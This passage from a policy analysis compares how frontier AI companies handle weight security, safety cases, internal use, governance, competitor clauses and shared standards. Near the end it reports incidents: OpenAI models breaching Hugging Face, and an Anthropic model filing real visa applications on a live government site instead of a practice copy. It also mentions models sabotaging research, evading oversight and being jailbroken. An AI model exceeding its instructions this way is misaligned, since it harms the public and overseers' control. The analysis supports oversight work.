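- **Level 5:** those agencies' top-priority operations.

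Google recommends security Level 4 for a model that can fully automate AI research and Level 3 for one that substantially accelerates it. For its CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds, it introduced "Security Level 2+" in April 2026, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's Level 2. These include background checks, reviews of training data for tampering, and mock attacks that imitate a well-resourced adversary.

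These are roughly the attackers RAND assigns to Level 3, so Google aims to defend against much of that level's threat without adopting the level itself. Level 2+ "may include" the extra measures, so no single one is compulsory. Google can also use less than the recommended level if it judges its existing security adequate.

Google reasons that the people a model would help most with a CBRN attack are unlikely to be able to steal it. This is a weak argument for modest security, because a skilled group could steal the weights and publish them for anyone to use.

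Anthropic takes a different view of insiders. Its current security standard, ASL-3, has not covered sophisticated insiders since May 2025. Anthropic argued that many people were more likely to gain unrestricted access through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model. It recommends roughly Level 4 security across the industry for models that could help design new weapons or automate AI research, but does not promise to reach that level alone.

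OpenAI does not use RAND's levels. It lists practices for High models, such as giving staff only the access they need, requiring several people to approve critical changes, and having outsiders audit its security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, argues that nobody can use principles like these to judge how secure a company is, and that OpenAI should name the attackers it expects to withstand.

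Meta promises heightened controls at both of its upper levels, High and Critical, but it qualifies the promise more heavily for the more dangerous models. At Critical, it promises the controls only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", a limit that does not appear at High. Meta may want this flexibility because the measures at Critical are much harsher, and it writes that they could be incompatible with active development.

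### How much proof is enough

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Makers of other dangerous technology, such as nuclear plants, have long written safety cases. Test results show only how often a company's safeguards failed in that test, so the company must also explain in its safety case why the test is a good guide to what will happen in use.

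Google requires a safety case whenever a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, but not for its lower tracked levels. Meta mentions safety cases only for loss of control. OpenAI requires a Safeguards Report, which sets out, for each path to harm, the safeguards against it, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

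Anthropic used to list specific controls for future models, but now considers such lists "overly rigid". It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead. It acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

To see how much the requirements differ, suppose Heron has crossed a biological threshold. With its safeguards on, it responds safely to 85% of dangerous questions, but to only 45% when testers use the usual jailbreaks.

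- **Meta** gives example criteria of 80% and 40% on a test of biological refusals. Heron passes both, although more than half of the jailbroken requests succeed. Meta says it may raise these figures, and it also wants strong additional evidence that the safeguards can resist attack.
- **Anthropic** recommends a strong case that people cannot reliably get around the safeguards. Heron would almost certainly fail.
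- **OpenAI** accepts any of three kinds of claim for each path to harm: the model resists jailbreaks, monitors catch misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Heron fails on the first but could pass on either of the others.
- **Google** would ask whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", taking into account how widely Larkspur plans to release Heron and how often people have tried this kind of misuse.

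*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify how much assurance the company wants, since reducing a risk sufficiently is the right standard for any danger. The word "acceptable" has the same weakness. Meta's figures are lenient, but outsiders can at least argue about them.

### Models used only inside the company

A model can be dangerous before any customer uses it, especially if it writes the company's code or helps train its successor. All four frameworks cover some internal use.

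Google requires no misuse safeguards for internal models that cross its CBRN, cyber or manipulation thresholds, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to address the risk from its own staff. It is stricter about AI research and misalignment, where it must assess and accept the risk before "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to automate AI research or build security systems.

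Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High for cyberattacks needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, while one that reaches High for self-improvement needs only security controls. This gap is odd, since a developer will want to make heavy use of a model that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's compliance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has a wider scope, with isolated environments during research and alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use.

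Anthropic relies more on disclosure. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated R&D than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Its regular Risk Reports always cover internal models that do large-scale research fully autonomously. Meta also assesses internal use regularly, but sends a summary to the authorities only "as appropriate".

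If Larkspur wanted Heron to run its training experiments unsupervised, Google's rules would require a formal risk assessment before the work began, but the public might never hear of it. Anthropic's rules would require Larkspur to inform the public, though possibly some weeks after the work had started.

### Who has the final say

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
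| Anthropic | Internal experts and, usually, trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is needed in one case |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, which can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Not stated |
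| Meta | Research, product and other reviewers | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated, though the board oversees compliance |

OpenAI gives its board the clearest power to overrule executives. Its advisory group is weaker than it sounds, because the company's leaders appoint its members to one-year terms and can make decisions without them.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a separate body whose trustees hold no stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve a report beforehand only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose.

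Meta's framework names the people responsible but is inconsistent about who must approve a deployment. One passage allows either the Chief AI Officer or the director to approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Google is the hardest to hold to account because its framework no longer names the councils involved.

### Outside review

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the main threats, its safeguards, the risk that remains, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must have an outsider review the report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D, and the public version leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time.

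A model's ability to help make biological weapons never triggers a compulsory review. If Heron could help a novice make such a weapon, Larkspur could redact half the report without having to show it to an outsider, unless the trust asked.

The rule is also unclear about automated R&D. Anthropic based its November declaration partly on what it expected from future models, so on a literal reading the company may not yet have a "highly capable" model. The policy's summary table lists outside review among the company's plans for this threshold and doesn't mention redactions, but according to a footnote, the table only summarises other sections.

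When a review does happen, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewers. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and they can publish their criticisms. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic's executives may have acted on the report before the review is finished. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished earlier.

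The other three companies leave outside review mostly to their own judgement. OpenAI works with outside testers "if we deem" that a model warrants it, and only when testing is "available and feasible". Google involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", and Meta consults outside experts "where appropriate". Unless a law requires more, each could skip outside review of a model that had crossed a threshold, release it, and still be following its framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's wording weaker but more honest than the 2023 wording, which promised independent audits that, it says, never happened.

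### Useful experiment or uneven protection

Variety in safeguards is useful if companies compare results and adopt what works. Some of this happens. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Its published figure for the cost of monitoring lets other developers work out whether they could afford the same. Companies can also learn quickly about classifiers and monitors, because testers can attack them and see within days whether they withstand the attacks.

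Companies learn much less from differences in how they protect weights. Thefts are rare and may go unnoticed, so a company could go years without finding out that its security is poor. One company's strong security also does not make up for another's weakness. Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models, and three face a 1% chance of theft each year while the fourth faces 10%. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is about 13% (1 − 0.99³ × 0.90). If the three careful companies eliminated their own risk, that chance would still be 10%.

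It is just as hard for outsiders to learn from differences in who decides. To tell whether OpenAI's advisory group works better than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, they would need to know how often each had objected to a release and what happened next. None of the four frameworks includes a commitment to publish that information.

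## Clauses that tie one company's safeguards to its rivals'

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks let them accept weaker safeguards when other companies' models are poorly protected. The clauses about rivals in Anthropic's current policy mostly call for more from the company when those rivals are careful or far behind.

The case for accepting weaker safeguards is that an attacker needs only one model. Suppose Quill, an invented company, releases a model that teaches novices to make a pathogen and refuses nobody. If Heron, the model made by its invented rival Larkspur, could give the same lessons, blocking them would protect few people, because an attacker could use Quill's model instead. Larkspur would still have to pay for its classifiers, which would still turn away some biologists with legitimate questions.

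### How OpenAI and Google count rivals' models

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
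- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Fortune reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it in April 2025. The requirement to remain more protective than a rival still lets a company weaken its safeguards substantially. If the rival's safeguards stop 20% of dangerous requests and the company's stop 90%, the company could let its own fall to 21% and still meet the requirement. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and the company itself judges whether it has met that condition.

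OpenAI's framework also lets the company take rivals into account without meeting any of the three conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient.

Google considers rivals' models in its ordinary assessment of misuse risk. If another public model has reached the same threshold and has less effective safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to add much risk. This is one of several factors it considers. Google does not promise to announce that it has relied on a rival's weaker safeguards, or to keep its own safeguards stronger than that rival's.

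Google's list of factors for releasing a model that can automate AI research doesn't include rivals' models. Google doesn't explain the omission, but there is a good reason for it. An attacker can switch from one chatbot to another, but a model that sabotages Google's own research adds danger regardless of what other companies have released. When protecting the weights of a model that can automate AI research, however, Google may accept security that matches what others apply to similar models.

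### How small additions accumulate

Suppose developers judge each new model only against the models that already exist, and allow it to add up to 0.5% to the chance of a catastrophe. If several companies release twenty models over a few years and each adds the full 0.5%, every model passes. If the risks are independent, the total risk is about 9.5% (1 − 0.995²⁰), although no company decided that 9.5% was acceptable. After 100 such releases, it would be about 39%.

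A fixed baseline would catch the problem earlier. If developers compared the total with a world that had none of these models and set a limit of 2%, the fifth release would fail because five releases add about 2.5%. But they would then have to decide which companies could use up the limit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* points out that a fixed standard could also hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

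The calculation assumes that each model adds some risk of its own. If all twenty gave the same help to the same attackers, the later ones would add almost nothing and the total would stay near 0.5%. Judging marginal risk works well for near-copies of existing models but badly for a series in which each model is slightly more dangerous than the last, which is closer to how frontier models have developed.

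### Anthropic's promise to pause, and its exceptions

Anthropic's early policies promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever the total risk from all developers. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor recklessly heading for an imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

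Version 2.2, from May 2025, was the last before the rewrite. In its opening sentence, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If the required safeguards were not ready, the company would first try temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would replace a deployed model with a weaker one, or delete the weights of a model it could not secure. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

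Anthropic put the exception in a footnote on page 13, attached to a paragraph about how the company could change the policy. It wrote that if another developer's conduct posed a serious risk to the world, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

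### What version 3.0 changed

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its general promise to pause, citing a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. The company argued that its old policy had aimed to make its own models acceptably safe, but the risk to society depends on every developer, and if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones could take the lead.

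Anthropic's second reason was that the old policy gave it a motive to conclude that a model was still below a high threshold, because declaring the threshold crossed could have forced the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, said the next level would have required protection against hackers working for states. He thought models might reach that level within two years, and saw no way to have the protection ready in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. By contrast, he credited the old policy with pushing Anthropic to build strong defences against jailbreaks, which was difficult but achievable.

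Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Safeguards that make the risk acceptable | Safeguards Anthropic expects to achieve alone |
| If rivals are careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic keeps to its own plans |
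| If rivals are careful | No extra duty | Anthropic must match them in some cases |
| If safeguards are not ready | Restrict the model and pause training | No general promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from states | Required for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |

Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards and could relax them if rivals did less. It now begins with more modest ones and adds to them if rivals do more, or if it has a clear lead. GovAI identifies this as one of the main differences from the earlier policy. Existing protections stayed in place, so the change mainly weakened promises about future models.

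An appendix sets out three situations in which rivals affect Anthropic's duties. They are the same in version 3.4, the current version.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
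| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

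A model counts as "highly capable" if it meets the threshold for automated AI R&D. Anthropic declared in November that this threshold had been met, so the promises to delay may now matter in practice. But the evidence they require is hard to get because companies rarely reveal what their unreleased models can do. Karnofsky acknowledged this problem. He described the appendix mainly as a way to signal Anthropic's intentions, and thought its benefits and drawbacks were both fairly small.

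Anthropic partly addresses the problem of accumulating risk by promising to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In the example of twenty releases, Anthropic would have to disclose the 9.5% risk but could still release the twenty-first model.

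### The charge of a broken promise

Critics said Anthropic had abandoned a promise that people had relied on, some of them when deciding where to work. One said employees had repeatedly told him the policy was binding. Others objected that the if-then structure had been the whole point of the policy, and that a company has not really committed itself if it can rewrite the commitment when keeping it becomes burdensome.

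Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been one of the main goals. He had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, and METR's proposal already suggested exceptions for cases where less careful developers rushed ahead. He said the goals were to make companies prepare safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He also thought that pausing alone in the political climate of early 2026 would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. But he regretted that the original policy had given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

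The policy's wording supports the critics more for 2023 than for later years. The 2023 version's exception, for an "extreme emergency", was narrow, so readers could reasonably expect Anthropic to pause in almost any ordinary competitive race. From October 2024 the exception was broad enough to cover such a race, but Anthropic put the promise in the opening sentence and the exception in a footnote. When Anthropic gave up the promise in February 2026, it did not use the exception. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops while others carry on, "has not yet arisen".

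Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, giving their own views in an assessment published by GovAI, disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three choices for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later rely on the exception, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the third, partly because relying on the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

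GovAI's main concern was that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Because a pause would have been costly for Anthropic, it would have been a believable warning and might have led governments to act. GovAI did not expect the same effect from a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but defends a release. It also lists commitments that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

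Williams and Freund also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic published its proposal for a federal law in June 2026, about three months after Williams and Freund last updated their assessment. The proposal partly answers their argument, though it is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than a pause.

### When comparisons lower standards and when they raise them

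The effect of a competitor clause depends partly on how careful companies are to begin with. Suppose Heron and Quill's model could give attackers about the same help. The table shows invented annual chances of a catastrophe, depending on which models have safeguards.

| | Quill's model has safeguards | Quill's model has none |
|---|---|---|
| Heron has safeguards | 1% | 5% |
| Heron has none | 5% | 5.2% |

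Suppose also that both companies accept any decision that adds no more than 0.5 percentage points to the risk. If both models have safeguards, neither company can remove its own, because that would add 4 points. But once Quill has removed its safeguards, Larkspur can remove its own too, because that adds only 0.2 points. Each company can then justify having no safeguards by pointing to the other, since restoring them alone would reduce the risk by only 0.2 points, even though restoring them together would reduce it by 4.2.

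Under these clauses, a single careless release can lead other developers to lower standards that were stable before. OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, because a company that has to stay more protective than its rival can't remove its safeguards completely, though it could still remove most of them. Public acknowledgement also helps, since governments and other developers learn that standards are falling while there may still be time to respond.

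Promises to match better safeguards can raise standards in a similar way. If Quill publishes a cheap classifier that halves successful jailbreaks, Larkspur adopts it. If Larkspur then improves the classifier, Quill adopts the improvement. This works only if companies can see each other's safeguards and afford to copy them, and it works much better if more than one company has made such a promise. Williams and Freund praised Anthropic's promise and encouraged others to make similar ones.

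Matching rivals' safeguards works better for jailbreak defences than for protection of model weights, because Anthropic may never get the "strong evidence" it requires about how a rival protects its weights. The cost condition leaves another gap, since Anthropic need not try to match a safeguard that is cheap for a rival with its own data centres but would cost Anthropic more.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is more fragile, because one careless competitor would release Anthropic from it, even if the others had excellent safeguards. If five rivals were close to building a highly capable model, and each independently had an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all five could do so would be about 33% (0.8⁵).

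### What companies did after February 2026

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open in return. SaferAI had already found commitments becoming vaguer at two companies in 2025. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges similar to Anthropic's. But Anthropic's change cannot have caused all of this, because OpenAI adopted its competitor clause ten months before version 3.0.

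Meta's April 2026 revision lets work on a Critical model continue with safeguards, which is the kind of change Williams and Freund had feared. But it also largely drops the "uniquely enable" test, which makes it harder to excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival's is just as dangerous.

In the compliance framework it published in May, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. This rule has no exception for what rivals do. OpenAI could still consider rivals when deciding what is "acceptable", a word it does not define. It also kept the Preparedness Framework, including the competitor clause, in force.

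In its April clarification, Anthropic said it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in situations its appendix does not cover. Its pause in general releases on 30 November supports Karnofsky's view that a company can stop without having promised to. But outsiders had no published rule for predicting the pause, and they have none for judging when Anthropic should end it.

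## What common standards achieve

A common standard is an attempt to get careless rivals to do more about safety, whereas competitor clauses let a company respond to them by doing less itself. Supporters also expect a common standard to make companies easier to compare, spread good practice, give legislators a basis for laws, and help companies learn from each other's failures. Much of the evidence comes from aviation and nuclear power. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) found that industry bodies had been key to improving safety in both.

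### Protection that depends on everyone

In version 3.1 of its framework, Google writes that some of its measures will protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on any one of them. If only four models have safeguards, the attacker can use the fifth and always succeed, so the other four companies' safeguards make no difference. If all five have safeguards, an attacker who tries every model succeeds about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), assuming the chances are independent. Real attackers are less thorough, so partial adoption would stop some of them, but a standard that covers most of an industry can still achieve much less than its membership suggests.

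The argument is sound for misuse and theft, but it doesn't apply to a model that might sabotage its own developer's research, because safeguards against sabotage help regardless of what rivals do. Voluntary standards also have trouble reaching every company. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories still had no framework for severe risks in December 2025. Some dangerous models are outside the frontier companies' control. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

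After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators realised that they were "hostages of each other", as Trout (2025) recounts in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. An accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against them all. The nuclear case shows that companies will cooperate to protect a shared reputation, and Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks AI developers share a reputation in the same way. But the case does not support Google's claim that some safeguards achieve little unless everyone has them, because a nuclear plant's own safety systems protect people nearby even if other operators are careless.

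### Comparing companies

Outsiders need only the old version of a company's policy to notice that the company has weakened it. Stelling and colleagues saw this way that xAI had changed "would" to "may". But outsiders need common terms to tell whether one company's policy is weaker than another's. In January 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* argued that frameworks differed too much for anyone to check one against another.

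In the earlier example of a laboratory trial, the companies' biological thresholds used different baselines, so the same result was a 3.2-fold improvement by OpenAI's measure and a 1.6-fold improvement by Google DeepMind's. If both companies used the same baseline, outsiders could see whether they had responded differently to the same evidence. A company that later abandoned the shared baseline would also have to explain why.

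Shared vocabulary alone doesn't make safety frameworks comparable. OpenAI and xAI define loss of control in nearly the same words, but only OpenAI publishes tiers for it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* therefore proposes a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For instance, a model must be able to find a weakness in its target before it can carry out a whole cyberattack alone. Companies could then test for the same skills and report the results in the same terms. The Frontier Model Forum could start work on the list, and formal standards bodies could finish it.

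### Spreading good practice

Companies could learn a lot from one another. In SaferAI's study, a company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies assessed would have scored 51%, while the median company scored 18%. But copying text doesn't necessarily spread good practice. xAI, for example, left out some of the more demanding parts of the passages it adapted.

The nuclear industry relies on inspections instead. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident, on the advice of a presidential panel. INPO visits plants, grades them, and shares what works. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive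 than anything the NRC does".

INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, backed by penalties. The industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to INPO members and bases premiums partly on inspection results. The regulator can revoke a plant's licence. In one case Trout describes, INPO got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information about the owner to the regulator.

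The United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, according to Camacho, but this is weak evidence that INPO improved safety, because serious accidents are rare and government regulation also tightened. Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 gives more direct support. It modelled INPO's effects and found that INPO had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

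That finding also helps explain why operators cooperate. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safer operation saves money. When INPO began, most American utilities also had a monopoly in their own region, so they rarely lost customers by sharing a safety method. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) credits aviation's safety partly to a rule that companies don't compete on safety.

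AI developers have weaker commercial reasons to adopt each other's safeguards. They compete for the same customers, and OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. Companies that have yet to see the benefits of membership also have less reason to join. Of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026.

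### A basis for law

Legislators can write better rules when companies have already tried them. California's SB 53 made an existing practice compulsory, which is why Anthropic supported it. The US nuclear regulator has gone further. A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO, an industry body.

Similar rules also let a company write one document for several governments, as OpenAI did with its compliance framework, though deadlines for reporting incidents still differ.

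An industry standard can also give a government a reason to do less. The NRC's chair has defended a plan to reduce inspections by pointing to the nuclear industry's strong safety culture. In AI, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government intervened further, according to a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

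Voluntary bodies can improve safety without new laws. The Flight Safety Foundation credits the US Commercial Aviation Safety Team with doing so, but airlines already had a regulator. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission considered a body like the nuclear industry's INPO for oil drilling. The commission's co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

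### Warnings that rivals can use

The clearest benefit so far in AI came from a single disclosure. According to Matias and Zhang, after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, other developers looked for similar incidents and quickly found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The developers did this without a common reporting system, but common definitions would make such searches easier to repeat and their results easier to compare.

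NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with two federal security agencies, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. A "near-miss" creates a foreseeable risk of such an incident without becoming one. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) applies the first definition to an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website instead of a practice copy. If an outsider had tricked the model into filing them, it would not have been a control incident. The distinction matters to rival developers because defences against outsiders may do nothing to stop a model that exceeds its instructions on its own.

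Aviation shows that a reporting system also needs to protect the people who report and share the lessons. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot who once misheard an instruction and entered restricted airspace explains why he reported himself. American pilots send such reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and protects their identities. Prompt reporting earns limited immunity for accidental violations, and every pilot can read the lessons. The system is voluntary for pilots, but the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) notes that aviation organisations with formal safety management systems must have a non-punitive reporting channel.

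AI companies have less protection than pilots and less reason to report incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid account could help someone sue them. One reader of the CircleID article added that air traffic controllers can see what a plane is doing without a report, whereas the public learns of AI incidents only when companies disclose them. AI companies may therefore be less likely than pilots to expect that an unreported incident will be discovered.

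The law fills only part of this gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from September 2026, notes that California officials considered the Hugging Face breach below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified European authorities, but EU rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. GovAI recommends requiring companies to report near-misses and testing legal protection for those that report early and candidly. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as future work.

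### What AI has of the older systems

| Support for cooperation | Nuclear power or aviation | Frontier AI, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | INPO inspects and grades nuclear plants | No industry inspectors; companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month |
| Peer pressure | INPO presses weak plants to improve | The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance but cannot enforce it |
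| Insurance | The nuclear mutual insurer requires INPO membership | No equivalent; in late 2025 Trout found that AI policies covered only small and medium product accidents |
| A regulator | The NRC can revoke licences | The EU can enforce its rules; American developers have no federal licence to lose |
| Safe reporting | Pilots report to NASA with limited immunity | Voluntary federal channels, without general immunity |

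Insurance alone was not enough even in nuclear power, where operators already had liability insurance before Three Mile Island. Trout argues that a mutual insurer, which the companies own together, gives them more reason to watch one another. He thinks the Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would supply some of what is missing, including accredited auditors. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Accreditation matters because, as *Beyond Training* (2026) argues, an assurance of compliance means little unless an independent party certifies it. But without a government agency behind it, the authority could not do what INPO did and use a regulator's powers against a stubborn member.

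### Objections to a common standard

One objection to common standards is that if every company must consent, they can require no more than the least willing company will accept. Recent American policy gives this some support. The White House drafted an order for a public-private AI regulator, but 李 reports that the plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Both companies then signed the one-page voluntary accord of 29 September.

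INPO partly avoided the problem by grading its members. A plant that meets the minimum can still get a poor grade and pay more for insurance, so it has a reason to keep improving. The planned AI authority would instead start with three willing companies. Its first evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though its standards could apply to them later. A small group can agree on stricter rules, but some protections work only if every developer takes part. A government could extend the group's rules to the whole industry, which is another reason the lack of a regulator matters.

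A second objection is that the science is too immature to standardise. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. INPO's practices developed around large conventional reactors, and Aalo Atomics, a start-up designing smaller ones, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. AI changes much faster than reactors do. Anthropic has already dropped its lists of specific controls for future models, calling them "overly rigid".

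This is a good argument against fixing thresholds and safeguards for years at a time, but a weaker one against common definitions and incident reports, which would provide the evidence needed to write better standards. NIST took roughly this approach, defining incidents first and leaving severity scores for later. But even definitions can be hard to change. *Safe for Whom?* warns that a reporting system's categories and working habits will have taken shape by the end of its pilot phase.

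Finally, common standards can favour large companies. If an audit costs $2 million, Larkspur might spend 0.01% of its $20 billion revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 10%. According to 李, some people fear that the new authority will become a barrier to entry and make it hard for developers of open models to help set the standards. California and New York limit the burden by requiring safety frameworks only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But attackers could also use a dangerous model from a small company, so exempting that company would defeat the purpose of a universal safeguard.

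Duties based on a model's abilities instead of its developer's revenue would avoid that gap but cost small companies more. Common standards can reduce the cost. A start-up that uses the Virology Capabilities Test doesn't have to recruit virologists to write its own questions, though it would still have to pay for the audit and for protecting its weights.

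## How a shared omission could defeat every framework at once

A common standard helps only with the dangers it covers. If every company works from the same list of dangers and the list omits one, no company tests for that danger, sets a threshold for it or builds safeguards against it. Every company's protections then fail for the same reason, which is called a common-mode failure.

Companies derive their thresholds, tests and safeguards from their threat models, so a danger left out of the threat models is left out of the rest too. If Larkspur, the invented company, leaves out a danger, rivals that started from the same threat models won't catch the omission. Safeguards against other dangers may still help by accident. For example, protecting the weights of Larkspur's model, Heron, stops a thief from misusing it, even in ways nobody has thought of.

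### Separate programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers have tried to prevent common-mode failures in software by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs every version and uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a given pair of versions will both fail on 1 input in a million.

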